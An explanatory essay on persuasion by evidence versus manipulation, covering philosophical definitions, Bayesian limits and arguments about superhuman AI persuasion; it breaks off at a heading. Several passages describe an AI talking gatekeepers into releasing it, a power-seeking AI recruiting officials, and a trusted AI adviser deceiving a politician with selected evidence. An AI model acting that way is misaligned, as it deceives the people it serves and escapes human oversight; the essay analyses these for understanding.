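# Limits on persuasion by evidence and on manipulation through cognitive flaws

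## Two kinds of influence and what a limit on each would mean

Persuasion is the deliberate use of communication to change what another person believes or does. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, companies that build AI systems usually distinguish influence that works through a listener's reasoning from influence that bypasses or weakens it. This distinction matters for whether a sufficiently skilled speaker could talk anyone into anything, a question that advanced AI has made pressing. Such a speaker might face a limit with a careful listener who weighs evidence but not with a frightened one, or the reverse.

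Suppose a man wants his elderly mother to stop driving. He might show her the result of her last eye test, remind her of two near-misses in the spring and give her the optician's telephone number. She can ring the optician, or answer that the other driver caused both near-misses, and if she is right, his case is much weaker. Or he might bring it up at ten every night for three weeks, when she is tired, and describe the child she is going to kill, until she hands over the keys. He makes the same request and gets the same result either way. The result may even be right both times, because how a person came to a belief does not settle whether it is true.

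The eye test and the telephone number are examples of rational persuasion, changing a belief or choice by giving evidence and reasons that the listener can examine and reject. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, borrows a stricter definition from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. The speaker must cause the change only by giving reasons for it, and must intend the whole process. The listener must change because she recognises at least some of those reasons. If the mother reads the eye test but gives up driving to end the quarrel, her son has given her reasons but has not rationally persuaded her.

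The nightly campaign is manipulation, which means changing a belief or choice by bypassing or degrading the listener's reasoning, for example through bias, emotional pressure, exhaustion or deceit. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for Google DeepMind's tests of its own models. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the speaker deliberately causes a false belief. The speaker can do this with a lie or with a true sentence. For example, the son could say that the optician has written to him about her eyes, and leave out that the letter gave her the all-clear.

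Coercion restricts a person's options by force or threat. Selling the mother's car would stop her driving without changing her opinion of her driving. Some manipulation has the same result. If the mother is worn down, she may hand over the keys while still believing she is perfectly safe on the road. Psychologists call this compliance, which means going along outwardly without believing, and distinguish it from internalisation, which means coming to believe.

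### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have found manipulation hard to define. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle sorts the main proposals by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each type of definition covers some tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative but misses others.

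In the popular picture of subliminal advertising, a message flashes past and the viewer buys a drink without having thought about it. This would be a pure case of bypassing deliberation, but Noggle thinks the picture is wildly exaggerated. If manipulation had to bypass deliberation altogether, there would be very little of it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a milder version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing well. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 90% survival rate, but would have refused one with a 10% death rate, does not usually notice that the wording influenced her.

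Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because the target generally knows exactly what is going on. A defender can reply that open influence is not manipulation, because a target who cannot resist it has been coerced, and one who can resist but gives in has merely acted on a bad reason. The reply is consistent, but it excludes most of what the son did in those three weeks. Widening the definition to any non-rational influence would include his behavior, but it would also include too much else, such as dressing well for a job interview.

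Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, raises a different objection to the bypassing view. He imagines a candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to religious voters. The plan works only if the voters infer that he shares their values and act on that inference, so it relies on their reasoning rather than bypassing it.

On the trickery account, which Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to put the target into a faulty mental state. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something barely relevant to the choice. Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, is the standard example. But emotional blackmail need not involve any error. For example, a mother may correctly believe that her son will sulk for a month if she keeps the car. Michael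 Cholbi's work on depleted self-control suggests one way to extend the account. Someone whose resistance has worn down may form an intention that does not reflect her considered values, and that intention could also count as a faulty state.

The account of manipulation as pressure best fits cases like sulking. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes plain that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but intimidated, so he takes it. He was neither forced nor persuaded, and Faden and her colleagues place manipulation between the two. Pure misdirection does not fit this account, since Iago can plant a handkerchief to mislead Othello without pressuring anyone. Most writers who describe manipulative pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

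Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both induce a mistake. On this proposal, pressure works when the target acts against her own better judgement, but it is unclear that she always does. A woman who gives up a car she seldom uses in exchange for peace at home may be right that the trade is worth it. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define "manipulation".

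We can ask about limits without settling this dispute, but it is a reason not to look for a single number. Hidden cues, induced errors and exhaustion may each have a different limit, so a finding about subliminal messages is poor evidence about the effect of wearing someone down over weeks.

### Cases between the two

The harder problem for a two-way division is influence that looks like argument and does not behave like it.

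Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives the case of Anna and Bob, who are discussing abortion. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she keeps quiet about them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions:

- the speaker is trying to persuade the listener of a thesis;
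- she sincerely holds the thesis to be true and justified;
- she knows of accurate evidence that the listener might take to count against it;
- she deliberately leaves that evidence out, for fear that it will mislead him;
- he has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Because of the last condition, a salesman or a barrister is not usually guilty of it, since everyone knows they argue one side. Lack of time is also an excuse, but a limited one. A speaker with ten minutes may fairly spend them on her best points, but if she never mentions the awkward fact in a long or repeated conversation, she has chosen to leave it out.

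A speaker can also influence people through selection without omitting anything from the public record. Mitchell argues, in an article on targeted messages, that a campaigner who chooses which arguments each audience sees is liable to mislead those audiences even if every message is rational persuasion. Gorin describes a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to decline a treatment. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, knowing that she would insist on the treatment if told that 90% survive. How far a speaker can shift a belief by choosing among true facts can partly be calculated, and the result depends on what the listener assumes about how the speaker chose them.

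Appeals to fear raise the opposite difficulty, because they can look like manipulation without being it. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets do not seem manipulative to most philosophers, even when they frighten people who already know that smoking kills and add no information. In Gorin's contrasting example, officials put out alarming statements through a compliant press to help pass a bill that enlarges their own powers. The trickery account can distinguish these cases by whether the fear fits the danger, as a smoker's fear of lung cancer does. McKenna makes a related point about a film that shows the inside of a factory farm with hardly any narration. The film gives viewers moral reasons without stating any, and a viewer who changes her mind in response may be as rational as someone persuaded by a written argument.

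A listener may also be given more arguments than she can check. McKenna retells a case from the philosopher George Tsai in which a father bombards his daughter with reasons to choose law school over graduate study in philosophy. The reasons may be good, but Tsai objects that their timing, and their coming from her father, make it harder for her to weigh the options herself. The volume of evidence can have a similar effect even without family authority. If the son had brought forty studies of older drivers, his mother could have checked any one of them, but not all forty before bed. She might reasonably think that so much evidence must amount to something, but this rule of thumb would mislead her if half the studies were worthless.

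The definitions classify this case differently. Mitchell and Douglas require that the listener act on reasons she recognises, and she arguably does. Akbulut and colleagues count rational persuasion as successful only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny, and she has not scrutinised it. Part of the answer lies in McKenna's distinction between the content of a message and the way a person processes it. In the psychological model he uses, people assess the merits of a case when they have the motive and the means, such as time, and otherwise rely on simple cues. The same leaflet can therefore persuade one reader rationally and sway another simply because it is long.

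The division is therefore imperfect but usable, provided it is applied to encounters rather than messages. One workable test is whether the change of mind would survive if the listener had rest, time and the facts that the speaker left out. The smoker's fear would survive, but Bob's agreement with Anna might well not. Nobody can apply the test to the forty studies until somebody reads them. This is why claim density, the number of checkable claims a speaker makes in a conversation, matters so much in the experiments with AI.

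The test does not show whether the influencer is to blame. In another of Gorin's cases, a man spends two months giving a friend sound arguments and honest advice, only so that she will believe an enormous lie at the end, but he has to leave the country before he can tell it. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her all along. Still, the beliefs he gave her would hold up under any amount of checking, which is more relevant to how far influence can depart from the evidence.

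### What a ceiling could be

A ceiling is the most that a given kind of influence could achieve, however skilled the speaker. The largest effect observed so far only shows that the ceiling is at least that high. Ceilings can have very different causes.

Some limits on persuasion would follow from logic. A speaker who may use only sound arguments cannot prove that seven eights are fifty-four, however intelligent the speaker is. The limit is looser on questions of fact, because honest evidence sometimes points to the wrong conclusion, but the speaker still cannot persuade a listener who weighs the evidence properly of more than it supports. The definition of manipulation includes no such connection to truth, so any limit in principle on manipulation must have a different basis.

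Human psychology limits both persuasion by evidence and manipulation through cognitive flaws. A valid proof three hundred pages long will convince few people who have to follow it themselves. Fear or fatigue may distort a listener's judgement only to a point before she stops paying attention, resists, or returns to her earlier view the next morning. These limits vary with the person and the request, so getting someone to buy a different brand of soap tells us little about getting her to abandon her religion.

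Access, time and attention set practical limits on influence. The son can talk to her every evening, while a stranger on the telephone has only until she hangs up. Circumstances can raise these limits without any gain in the speaker's skill, as when the listener cannot leave the room. More time can help the speaker, but it also lets the listener sleep on the matter or ring the optician.

How dangerous a superhuman persuader could be depends heavily on which of these limits exist and which kind of influence they apply to. If logic limits rational persuasion, such a speaker could convince anyone of anything only by using manipulation or evidence that listeners do not check. If human psychology also keeps the effects of manipulation small for most people, extra skill would add little. But if the only limits on manipulation are practical, people's safety depends on their circumstances, especially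 whether they can walk away and consult someone else.

### Units of measurement

Experiments report persuasion in several units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another.

A percentage point, or pp, is one point on a 0–100 scale of agreement or belief. If people who talk to a persuader move on average from 40 to 48, while a comparison group moves from 40 to 43, the effect is 5 pp. Everyone in this example could still be below 50, so a 5 pp effect does not mean that 5% of people changed sides.

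The standardised effect, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores within the groups. If the persuaded group averages 54 and the comparison group 50, with a standard deviation of 20 in each, d is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average person in the persuaded group scores higher than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With a standard deviation of 10, the same four-point difference would give a d of 0.4.

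Odds ratios suit outcomes that either happen or do not, such as signing a petition. If 24 people out of 120 sign without pressure, the odds are 24 to 96, or one to four. If 40 out of 120 sign under pressure, the odds are 40 to 80, or one to two. The odds ratio is 2, although the share of signers has risen only from 20% to 33%. For a rare act, the same odds ratio means a much smaller rise in percentage points, such as from 1% to just under 2%.

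None of these units shows whether a belief changed through evidence or through manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to rate a belief on a 0–100 scale before and after a conversation with a model, and compared the change with that of people who had read information cards. They call the result "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because the change might come from fair argument, manipulative cues or both.

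All of these measures are also usually averages. A mean shift of 4 percentage points among a hundred people could mean that each moved by four points, or that ninety-five did not move and five moved by eighty. The first pattern would matter in a close election but would barely affect any one voter. The second would be a disaster for five people, and a speaker who could identify such people in advance could target only them. Noggle suggests that financial, social or emotional desperation makes people especially vulnerable to pressure, and that some tactics, such as making a person doubt her own judgement, leave her easier to manipulate the next time. Researchers cannot ethically make volunteers vulnerable in these ways. Akbulut and colleagues recruited their 10,101 participants through crowd-working platforms and kept the possible harm low by design, so their averages are little guide to how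 a desperate person would respond.

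## What the arguments about superhuman persuasion assume

People who predict superhuman persuasion are seldom talking about average effects. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites this alongside an October 2026 post by Elon Musk, who expects many people to "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", meaning won over at the first attempt. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper, draws on computer science to argue that AI will far exceed human persuasive ability within our lifetimes.

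Neither post specifies a persuasion task. Altman's forecast would be true if a chatbot could move opinions on rail fares a few points further than the best human campaigner, or if it could talk a contented man into leaving his family. The order he predicts is a little puzzling if he means rational persuasion, because finding good evidence and seeing how it bears on someone's situation are a large part of general intelligence, though perhaps a quick command of facts would be enough. The order is easier to understand if he means manipulation, since a system that understood little else might learn from millions of conversations which phrases make people give way.

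### Better arguments or irresistible words

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the economist Bryan Caplan and the host, Rob Wiblin, discussed how much intelligence alone can achieve. In a well-known dismissal, Caplan said he was confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. Wiblin agreed, but a person can agree and still worry a good deal about persuasive AI. If Caplan is right, a very short message cannot override an overwhelming preference at one hearing. The same speaker might still succeed with a smaller request and six months of daily conversation.

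People who believe in superhuman persuasion often mean that salesmen, politicians and preachers already win over some listeners by talking, and that a machine will do it more often. A sceptic who answers that no one can talk every listener into any belief or action is denying a claim they never made. A sceptic may also take the term to mean normal conversation that somehow always works, when the person using it includes blackmail, bribes, drugs and hypnosis as well.

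Ranking the possible outcomes from weakest to strongest makes the disagreement easier to locate. In the weakest, a machine persuades less well than a friend or a decent car salesman, and in the next it matches them. In a stronger one, it gets some people to devote their lives to a cause, as the most charismatic leaders have done. In still stronger ones, it does this to a great many people at once with a different approach for each, or it gets individuals to act far out of character by means nobody understands. In the strongest, it plays a noise and the listener's arm moves. Caplan's ten words belong near the strongest end, while Altman's forecast could come true with a much weaker outcome.

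The main argument against the highest levels of superhuman persuasion is that conversation is too narrow a channel. A chess program that starts without half its pieces can lose to a mediocre player, however well it calculates, and a machine limited to 500 words of text may be similarly handicapped. The machine also lacks information about its listener. Two computers can display the same screen while running different operating systems, and an attack that takes over one will do nothing to the other. Someone who sees only the screen cannot tell which attack to use, and a conversation reveals about as little of what is happening in a listener's brain.

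The narrowness of the channel is a good reason to doubt that influence can bypass reasoning altogether, since that would require detailed knowledge of the particular brain. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the power of rational persuasion, because a few words are enough to tell a man that his house is on fire, and he will stop whatever he is doing. A channel can also widen, from text to voice and video, or from one conversation to years of them, so anyone who relies on its narrowness should say how narrow it has to stay.

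### Offers, threats and bargains

Suppose the son who wants his mother to stop driving offers to pay for her taxis. She may comply without being convinced, because he has used his money to create a new reason rather than pointing out one she already had. Bribery works the same way, except that the person who takes the money gives up something he should not sell, such as his loyalty as a guard. Blackmail creates a reason by threat. In all these cases, the words only convey the terms, and the listener responds to the speaker's control over money, favours or secrets.

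Influence through offers or threats is limited mainly by how much the speaker can give or threaten. An AI that got past a guard by paying him a million dollars would have shown that it was rich. If it had promised him money that did not exist, it would have manipulated him by deceit.

Trade is harder to set aside, because one of the more careful arguments for superhuman persuasion relies on it. According to this argument, the easiest way to get someone to do something is to show them truthfully that they will benefit. A persuader who can offer only his own goods soon runs out of such cases. A market maker, a financial firm that stands ready to buy from anyone selling and sell to anyone buying, profits by connecting people who want different things. Robert Caro's biography *Master of the Senate* describes Lyndon Johnson doing something similar in the US Senate of the 1950s. The post of Democratic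 leader carried almost no formal power, and its two previous holders had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee places as open to exchange. Seniority had matched them poorly to what senators wanted, so he could arrange swaps that pleased people and left them in his debt. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more deals and would not have to lie about any of them. On this view, such a machine could do a great deal through rational persuasion alone.

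However, it is a lower bound on getting people to act, and it provides little evidence about changing what they believe. Johnson's colleagues only had to accept that a seat was available and that he could deliver it, and both were true. He also badgered them relentlessly, and they knew that displeasing him could lose them later favours, so threat played some part even in the model case.

Critics add that people often aren't persuaded by being told truthfully how something would benefit them. Health campaigns have told people the truth about exercise for decades, while fad diets spread through celebrities and exaggeration. Defenders reply that exercise is unappealing because it takes effort now for a benefit in thirty years, whereas a diet provides company and a sense of control this week. This explains both cases, but it risks making the theory impossible to refute, since whatever people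 do could be counted as having been in their interest. A testable version would have to specify the benefit in advance.

The argument is disturbing because it does not require anyone to be fooled. Each person gains from her own deal but may dislike the power the deals together give the broker. If she alone refuses, she loses the benefit and hardly slows the broker. Competition might force brokers to accept a smaller share, unless the one with the best information keeps pulling ahead.

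### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, played the part of a confined AI in chats with two people, and both let him out. He was trying to settle a dispute with people who kept telling him that a dangerous AI could do no harm if its makers sealed it in a computer and talked to it only by text, because they could always refuse to release it. He invited two of them to act as gatekeeper in a private chat of at least two hours, and offered to pay the first $10 and the second $20 if they held out.

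He played three more games for much higher stakes, as he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). He won one, lost two and stopped, partly because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Yudkowsky wrote the rules down after the second game and says he had already followed them. They let the AI player lie and use almost any psychological means, but the AI player may not offer the gatekeeper real money, have anyone threaten him, or trick him into typing the words that release the AI. The rules therefore allow both rational persuasion and manipulation. Outsiders cannot tell which of them worked, because the players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky has said only that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way". Because of the secrecy, onlookers cannot read the winning argument and declare that it would never have worked on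 them, but they also cannot find out whether it would have.

The gatekeeper gives up several ordinary protections. He has to stay in the conversation and can't consult real friends. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. If he wants to test a promised cure for cancer, the AI player supplies the result. He can still refuse for no reason, but he also knows that he is typing to a man and that nothing dangerous will get out, which presumably makes it easier to say yes. Many articulate prisoners have years to work on their guards, and very few talk their way out.

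Even so, the first two gatekeepers had found it hard or impossible to imagine words that would change their minds, and Yudkowsky changed them. This counts against being confident that one cannot be persuaded just because one cannot think of a convincing argument. Yudkowsky says that such a person has merely run a mental search that "hasn't yet turned up a path", which leaves open whether a path exists. The later players were also curious rather than convinced that they could not lose, so his two defeats could reflect the stakes, the players or luck. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

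### Outdoing the best human persuaders

Another dispute is whether the most persuasive people in history show the limits of persuasion. Some people can easily imagine an AI matching L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubt that anything could found a cult that attracts people who normally avoid cults. Some of them add that evolution has already optimised human persuasion, unlike mathematical ability. The usual reply is that the most extreme known case doesn't show where the limit is. An ancient Athenian who took the coldest day in Athens for the lowest possible temperature would have been wrong by hundreds of degrees. Finding absolute zero took experiment and theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of persuasion.

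The reply is right about the ceiling on persuasion, but the historical record may overstate how much successful persuaders owed to skill. We remember the few who succeeded and forget rivals who may have been just as gifted. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and the empress was isolated at court. Had the imperial family been different, he might have remained a wandering holy man. If circumstances explain much of such success, we should not expect a machine to match it just by being as skilled.

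A more promising argument starts from differences between listeners. Most people may be susceptible to some persuader, even though no single persuader works on most of them. A machine that combined the strengths of the best persuaders would therefore surpass any one of them. The gain depends on how much their audiences overlap. Suppose each of ten persuaders can win over 8% of listeners. If the ten groups do not overlap, a machine that always chose the right approach would win over 80%. If success with each approach is independent of success with the others, it would win over about 57%. If all ten persuaders succeed with the same easily led people, it would still win over only 8%.

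The machine would also have to choose its pitches well early on, since a listener who has heard nine failed pitches is unlikely to consider the tenth fairly. Human persuaders also have some advantages that are hard to copy in a chat window. For example, a mother can get her son to send flowers partly because he will have to face her if he forgets.

The most technical argument is that a persuader could simulate its listener. Game-playing programs choose moves by exploring many ways the game could continue and favouring those that end well. Similarly, a persuader with a good model of its listener could try a thousand replies on the model, follow each conversation for a few turns and send the most promising reply. It would also never lose patience or say something stupid in anger.

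This depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the real differences between replies and the model's errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. A reply that the model rates ten points better than average will then be, on average, five points better. Searching more widely still helps, but on average only half of each predicted gain is real. Data from real conversations could improve the model, but lasting changes of belief take a long time to observe. Purchases are easier to count, so a machine might become excellent at selling long before it became excellent at changing beliefs.

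Neither combination nor simulation determines whether persuasion works through evidence or through cognitive flaws. In a search for replies that produce agreement, the best reply will usually be the best available evidence if the listener checks everything, but it may be an invented statistic if she is tired or trusting.

### When modest skill might be enough

Some arguments do not depend on any AI being a great persuader. Advertisers already test messages on different audiences, and recommendation systems choose what people read. Chatbots could also influence people, as could assistants that coach a human speaker through a difficult conversation. Such tools and the defences against them may improve only gradually, but small gains can compound. If an idea spreads 10% better at each round of retelling, after twenty rounds it will be reaching nearly seven times as many people as it otherwise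 would, provided rival ideas do not improve too.

One imagined tool takes any conclusion and any audience and returns the arguments that would most convince that audience. The tool starts from the conclusion and would produce equally polished arguments for the opposite one, though its output looks like rational persuasion because readers can examine every argument. If everyone used it, readers would face far more arguments than they could check. They might sensibly stop listening to arguments and instead trust speakers who seemed to be on their side. This would protect them from the tool, but they would also ignore good evidence.

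An AI seeking power might need to win over only a few well-placed people. If it had a 1% chance with each of 300 officials and executives, and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 95% chance of winning over at least one. But one failed attempt could put the others on guard, so the attempts might not be independent. Proponents answer that an AI can wait for a crisis, as Lenin waited years for a war, and back whichever human allies make progress. They consider the heads of AI companies likely targets because these people already hope their own products will turn out well.

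This argument mostly assumes manipulation through flattery, attachment or a sense of mission, though an ally may also trade help for power. Its supporters cite users who damaged their own lives after becoming absorbed in conversations with chatbots. Those cases show that some people are very susceptible, but the argument requires someone who is both susceptible and powerful.

An AI could also persuade people because they have come to trust it. *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) grants that a stranger should have no easy way to manipulate people, but warns that long contact with AI companions and assistants could create new openings. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) develops this into a scenario about a busy politician. Her AI has given her excellent advice for years, and once, when she ignored it, the mistake cost her state $40 million.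 Now it tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. A think-tank report, her chief of staff's remarks and many constituents' emails all seem to support this, though each traces back partly to the same AI. When she asks for counterarguments, it shows her the weakest ones.

The scenario assumes systems that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely. To deceive someone, these systems need a plausible falsehood and a listener with good reason to trust them. They do not need to be able to convince anyone of an absurdity such as 1 + 1 = 3. The politician's trust is reasonable, because she would lose much of the benefit of having the adviser if she checked every claim. The systems deceive her partly by choosing which true evidence to show her. Rival AIs might expose the deception if they had both the motive and the access, but she would then have to decide which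 AI to believe.

McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people, because humans are generally vigilant about who is trying to influence them and why. He worries instead about who does the persuading and how much of it they can do. A company or government with enough money could produce so many sound-looking arguments that they dominate the ones the public draws on. This concern applies even if every message is rational persuasion and the sender believes it. McKenna can therefore reject Altman's forecast and still agree with those who think modest persuasive skill would be enough to make AI dangerous.

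Because the arguments depend on different kinds of influence, different observations would count against them.

| Argument | Route to influence | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: superhuman persuasion comes before general intelligence | Unspecified; manipulation fits the predicted order most easily | AI matches people at most intellectual work while the best humans still beat it at a persuasion task named in advance |
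| Yudkowsky: a person can talk a gatekeeper round, so a superior AI could | Rational persuasion or manipulation, without real bribes or threats | Committed gatekeepers hold out through a long series of recorded games against the strongest models |
| A machine could combine the best persuaders' strengths | Either | The same few listeners give way to every approach |
| A machine could test replies on a simulated listener | Either, whichever wins agreement | Replies that succeed in simulation do no better than ordinary ones with real people |
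| Persuasion tools will gradually degrade public reasoning | Manipulation and arguments nobody checks | As the tools spread, people get better at rejecting false conclusions |
| A broker of deals needs no manipulation | Trade, with honest information about the terms | An AI that knows many people's wants finds few acceptable deals that human brokers had missed |
| A few well-placed recruits are enough | Mainly manipulation, sometimes trade | Powerful people resist approaches that work on vulnerable users, or early failures alert the rest |
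| A trusted AI adviser can mislead | Deception, including selected true evidence | Busy users of a reliable adviser catch most of the false claims planted in its advice |
| Caplan: no ten words could make him kill himself | Denies that a brief message can override a strong preference | A short message reliably makes unwilling people act against such a preference |
| A narrow channel limits any intelligence | Denies control that bypasses reasoning | Text or sound alone reliably produces specific, out-of-character acts |
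| Nobody could outdo the best cult founders | Denies large gains by any route | An AI wins lasting devotion from many people who had rejected similar movements |
| McKenna: scale matters more than skill | Rational persuasion in large quantities | A single AI conversation shifts firm convictions much further than the best human persuader can |

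## How far evidence can move a listener who reasons well

We can calculate exactly how far evidence should move a listener who weighs it correctly. Suppose the mother who is still driving thinks there is a 20% chance that her eyesight has fallen below the legal standard. She takes a screening test that fails 80% of drivers with substandard sight and 10% of those with adequate sight, and she does not pass.

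The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. In *How to sort evidence from B.S*, Greenberg and Travis M. recommend asking for this ratio rather than whether an observation is consistent with a claim. If both groups of drivers failed the test equally often, her result would be consistent with bad eyesight but would give her no evidence either way.

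Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs such changes of belief, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is a chance of 67%. A headcount gives the same answer. Among 1,000 drivers in her position, 200 have substandard sight and 160 of them fail, while 80 of the other 800 fail. So 160 of the 240 who fail, or two-thirds, have substandard sight.

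Her son's eloquence does not appear in the rule. A muddled explanation of the test might leave her short of 67%, and a clear one will bring her to 67%, but if a moving speech takes her to 90%, she has made a mistake. Telling her the result ten times adds no evidence. His fluency adds none either if he would have been just as fluent in arguing that her eyes were fine.

More evidence can bring her close to certainty. After failing a second test of the same quality, she should be 94% sure, and after a third, more than 99%. Even someone who began at one in a million would reach about 68% after failing seven such tests. The tests must be independent, so repeating one on the same faulty machine would not count. Rational persuasion can bring a listener arbitrarily close to certainty about a true claim, as long as the evidence exists and the listener did not start at exactly zero.

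If a claim is false, honest evidence will favour it with a likelihood ratio of at least 76 no more than one time in 76, and the same holds for any other number. This is because the likelihood ratio, averaged over all possible results when the claim is false, is exactly 1. On the screening test, a driver with adequate sight has a 10% chance of a result with ratio 8 and a 90% chance of one with ratio 2/9, and these average to 1.

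To raise his mother's confidence that something is wrong with her eyes from 20% to 95%, the son needs test results that are 76 times as likely if something is wrong as if her eyes are fine. If her eyes are fine, his chance of ever getting such results honestly is at most one in 76. This limit holds even if he chooses the tests, orders new ones for as long as he likes and stops when the results suit him, as long as she sees every result and knows how reliable each test is.

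### Why a listener should expect no net push

Before taking the first test, the mother can work out where each result would leave her. She has a 24% chance of failing, which would raise her belief to 67%, and a 76% chance of passing, which would lower it to about 5%. Weighted by their chances, those two beliefs average 20%, exactly where she started. In general, if H is the claim and E the evidence,

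P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) illustrates the rule with witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. In these trials, a wicked life was proof of guilt, but so was a good one, because witches supposedly took care to seem virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison also counted against the accused. But if calm is evidence of guilt, fear must be evidence of innocence. A listener who expects to become more convinced whatever the evidence turns out to be has either misread it or should already be more convinced.

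That average is based on the listener's own beliefs, however, and someone with different beliefs will expect a different one. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer, on average, to his own starting point. Suppose the son puts the chance of substandard sight at 60%. He expects the screening test to move his mother, on average, from 20% to about 37%, and she expects it to move him from 60% to about 41%. Both are reasoning correctly, and both may want the test. A speaker who knows the truth can therefore expect honest evidence to bring a listener towards it on average, even though the listener can't predict which way her own belief will move.

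A speaker can also change what a listener does without shifting her average belief. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must by law report the full result. If the investigation were perfect, the judge would convict 30 of every 100 defendants.

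The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less accurate investigation. It incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, but she convicts anyway because, given the evidence, no other decision would be better. Averaged over all 100 defendants, the probability of guilt she assigns is still 30%.

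No investigation could convict more than 60% of defendants, because her beliefs must average 30% and each conviction needs a belief of at least 50%. If she required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get at most about 33%, barely more than a perfect investigation would give him. She also loses nothing by listening. She would have been right about 70 defendants in a hundred if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, and she is still right about 70 after the blunt investigation, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit.

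### Showing only the favourable evidence

Unlike the prosecutor, most persuaders can hide results. Suppose a company runs ten small trials of a sleep remedy. A favourable result is twice as likely if the remedy works as if it does not, so its likelihood ratio is 2, and an unfavourable result has a ratio of 1/2. Five trials are favourable and five unfavourable, but the company's leaflet describes only the favourable ones.

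A customer who starts at 20% and takes the leaflet at face value doubles her odds five times. This turns odds of 1 to 4 into 8 to 1, so she is now 89% sure that the remedy works. A customer who knows that the company ran ten trials can infer that the other five went against the remedy. She doubles her odds five times, then halves them five times, and ends up back at 20%, which is what the full record supports.

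Every sentence in the leaflet is true, so experimenters who tell an AI to use only true claims do not prevent this kind of influence unless they also control which true claims it picks.

How far a report should move a listener, and in which direction, depends on how the speaker chose what to report. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal prior probability. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he would have reported those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. The listener therefore has to consider why this speaker would report these flips, as well as how they landed.

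In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky considers a salesman hired to argue that a certain box contains a diamond. A listener's confidence should rise as the salesman keeps making good points, then drop sharply when he stops, because she now knows from his silence that he has no more.

Yudkowsky warns that this reasoning is easy to abuse, since a listener can dismiss any unwelcome argument because somebody selected it. Someone who knows a subject well has probably already seen the best evidence for her side. When an opponent leaves that evidence out, she learns nothing new about what else exists, and the facts he mentioned against her view still count.

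A single true statement can also leave a listener worse off. *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda* (Franke and van Rooij, 2015) gives an example, recast here as an investment. A woman can take a certain gain of 2 or a gamble that pays -1, 1, 3, 7, -1 or 1, depending on which of six equally likely conditions holds. The gamble's average payoff is about 1.7, so she prefers the certain gain. Then a broker truthfully tells her that the last two conditions do not hold. The average of the remaining four payoffs is 2.5, so she gambles, and if the first condition holds, she loses 1 when she could have gained 2. If she knows that the broker wants her to gamble whatever the facts, she should ask why he ruled out those two conditions and said nothing about the other four.

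### How sceptical listeners force disclosure

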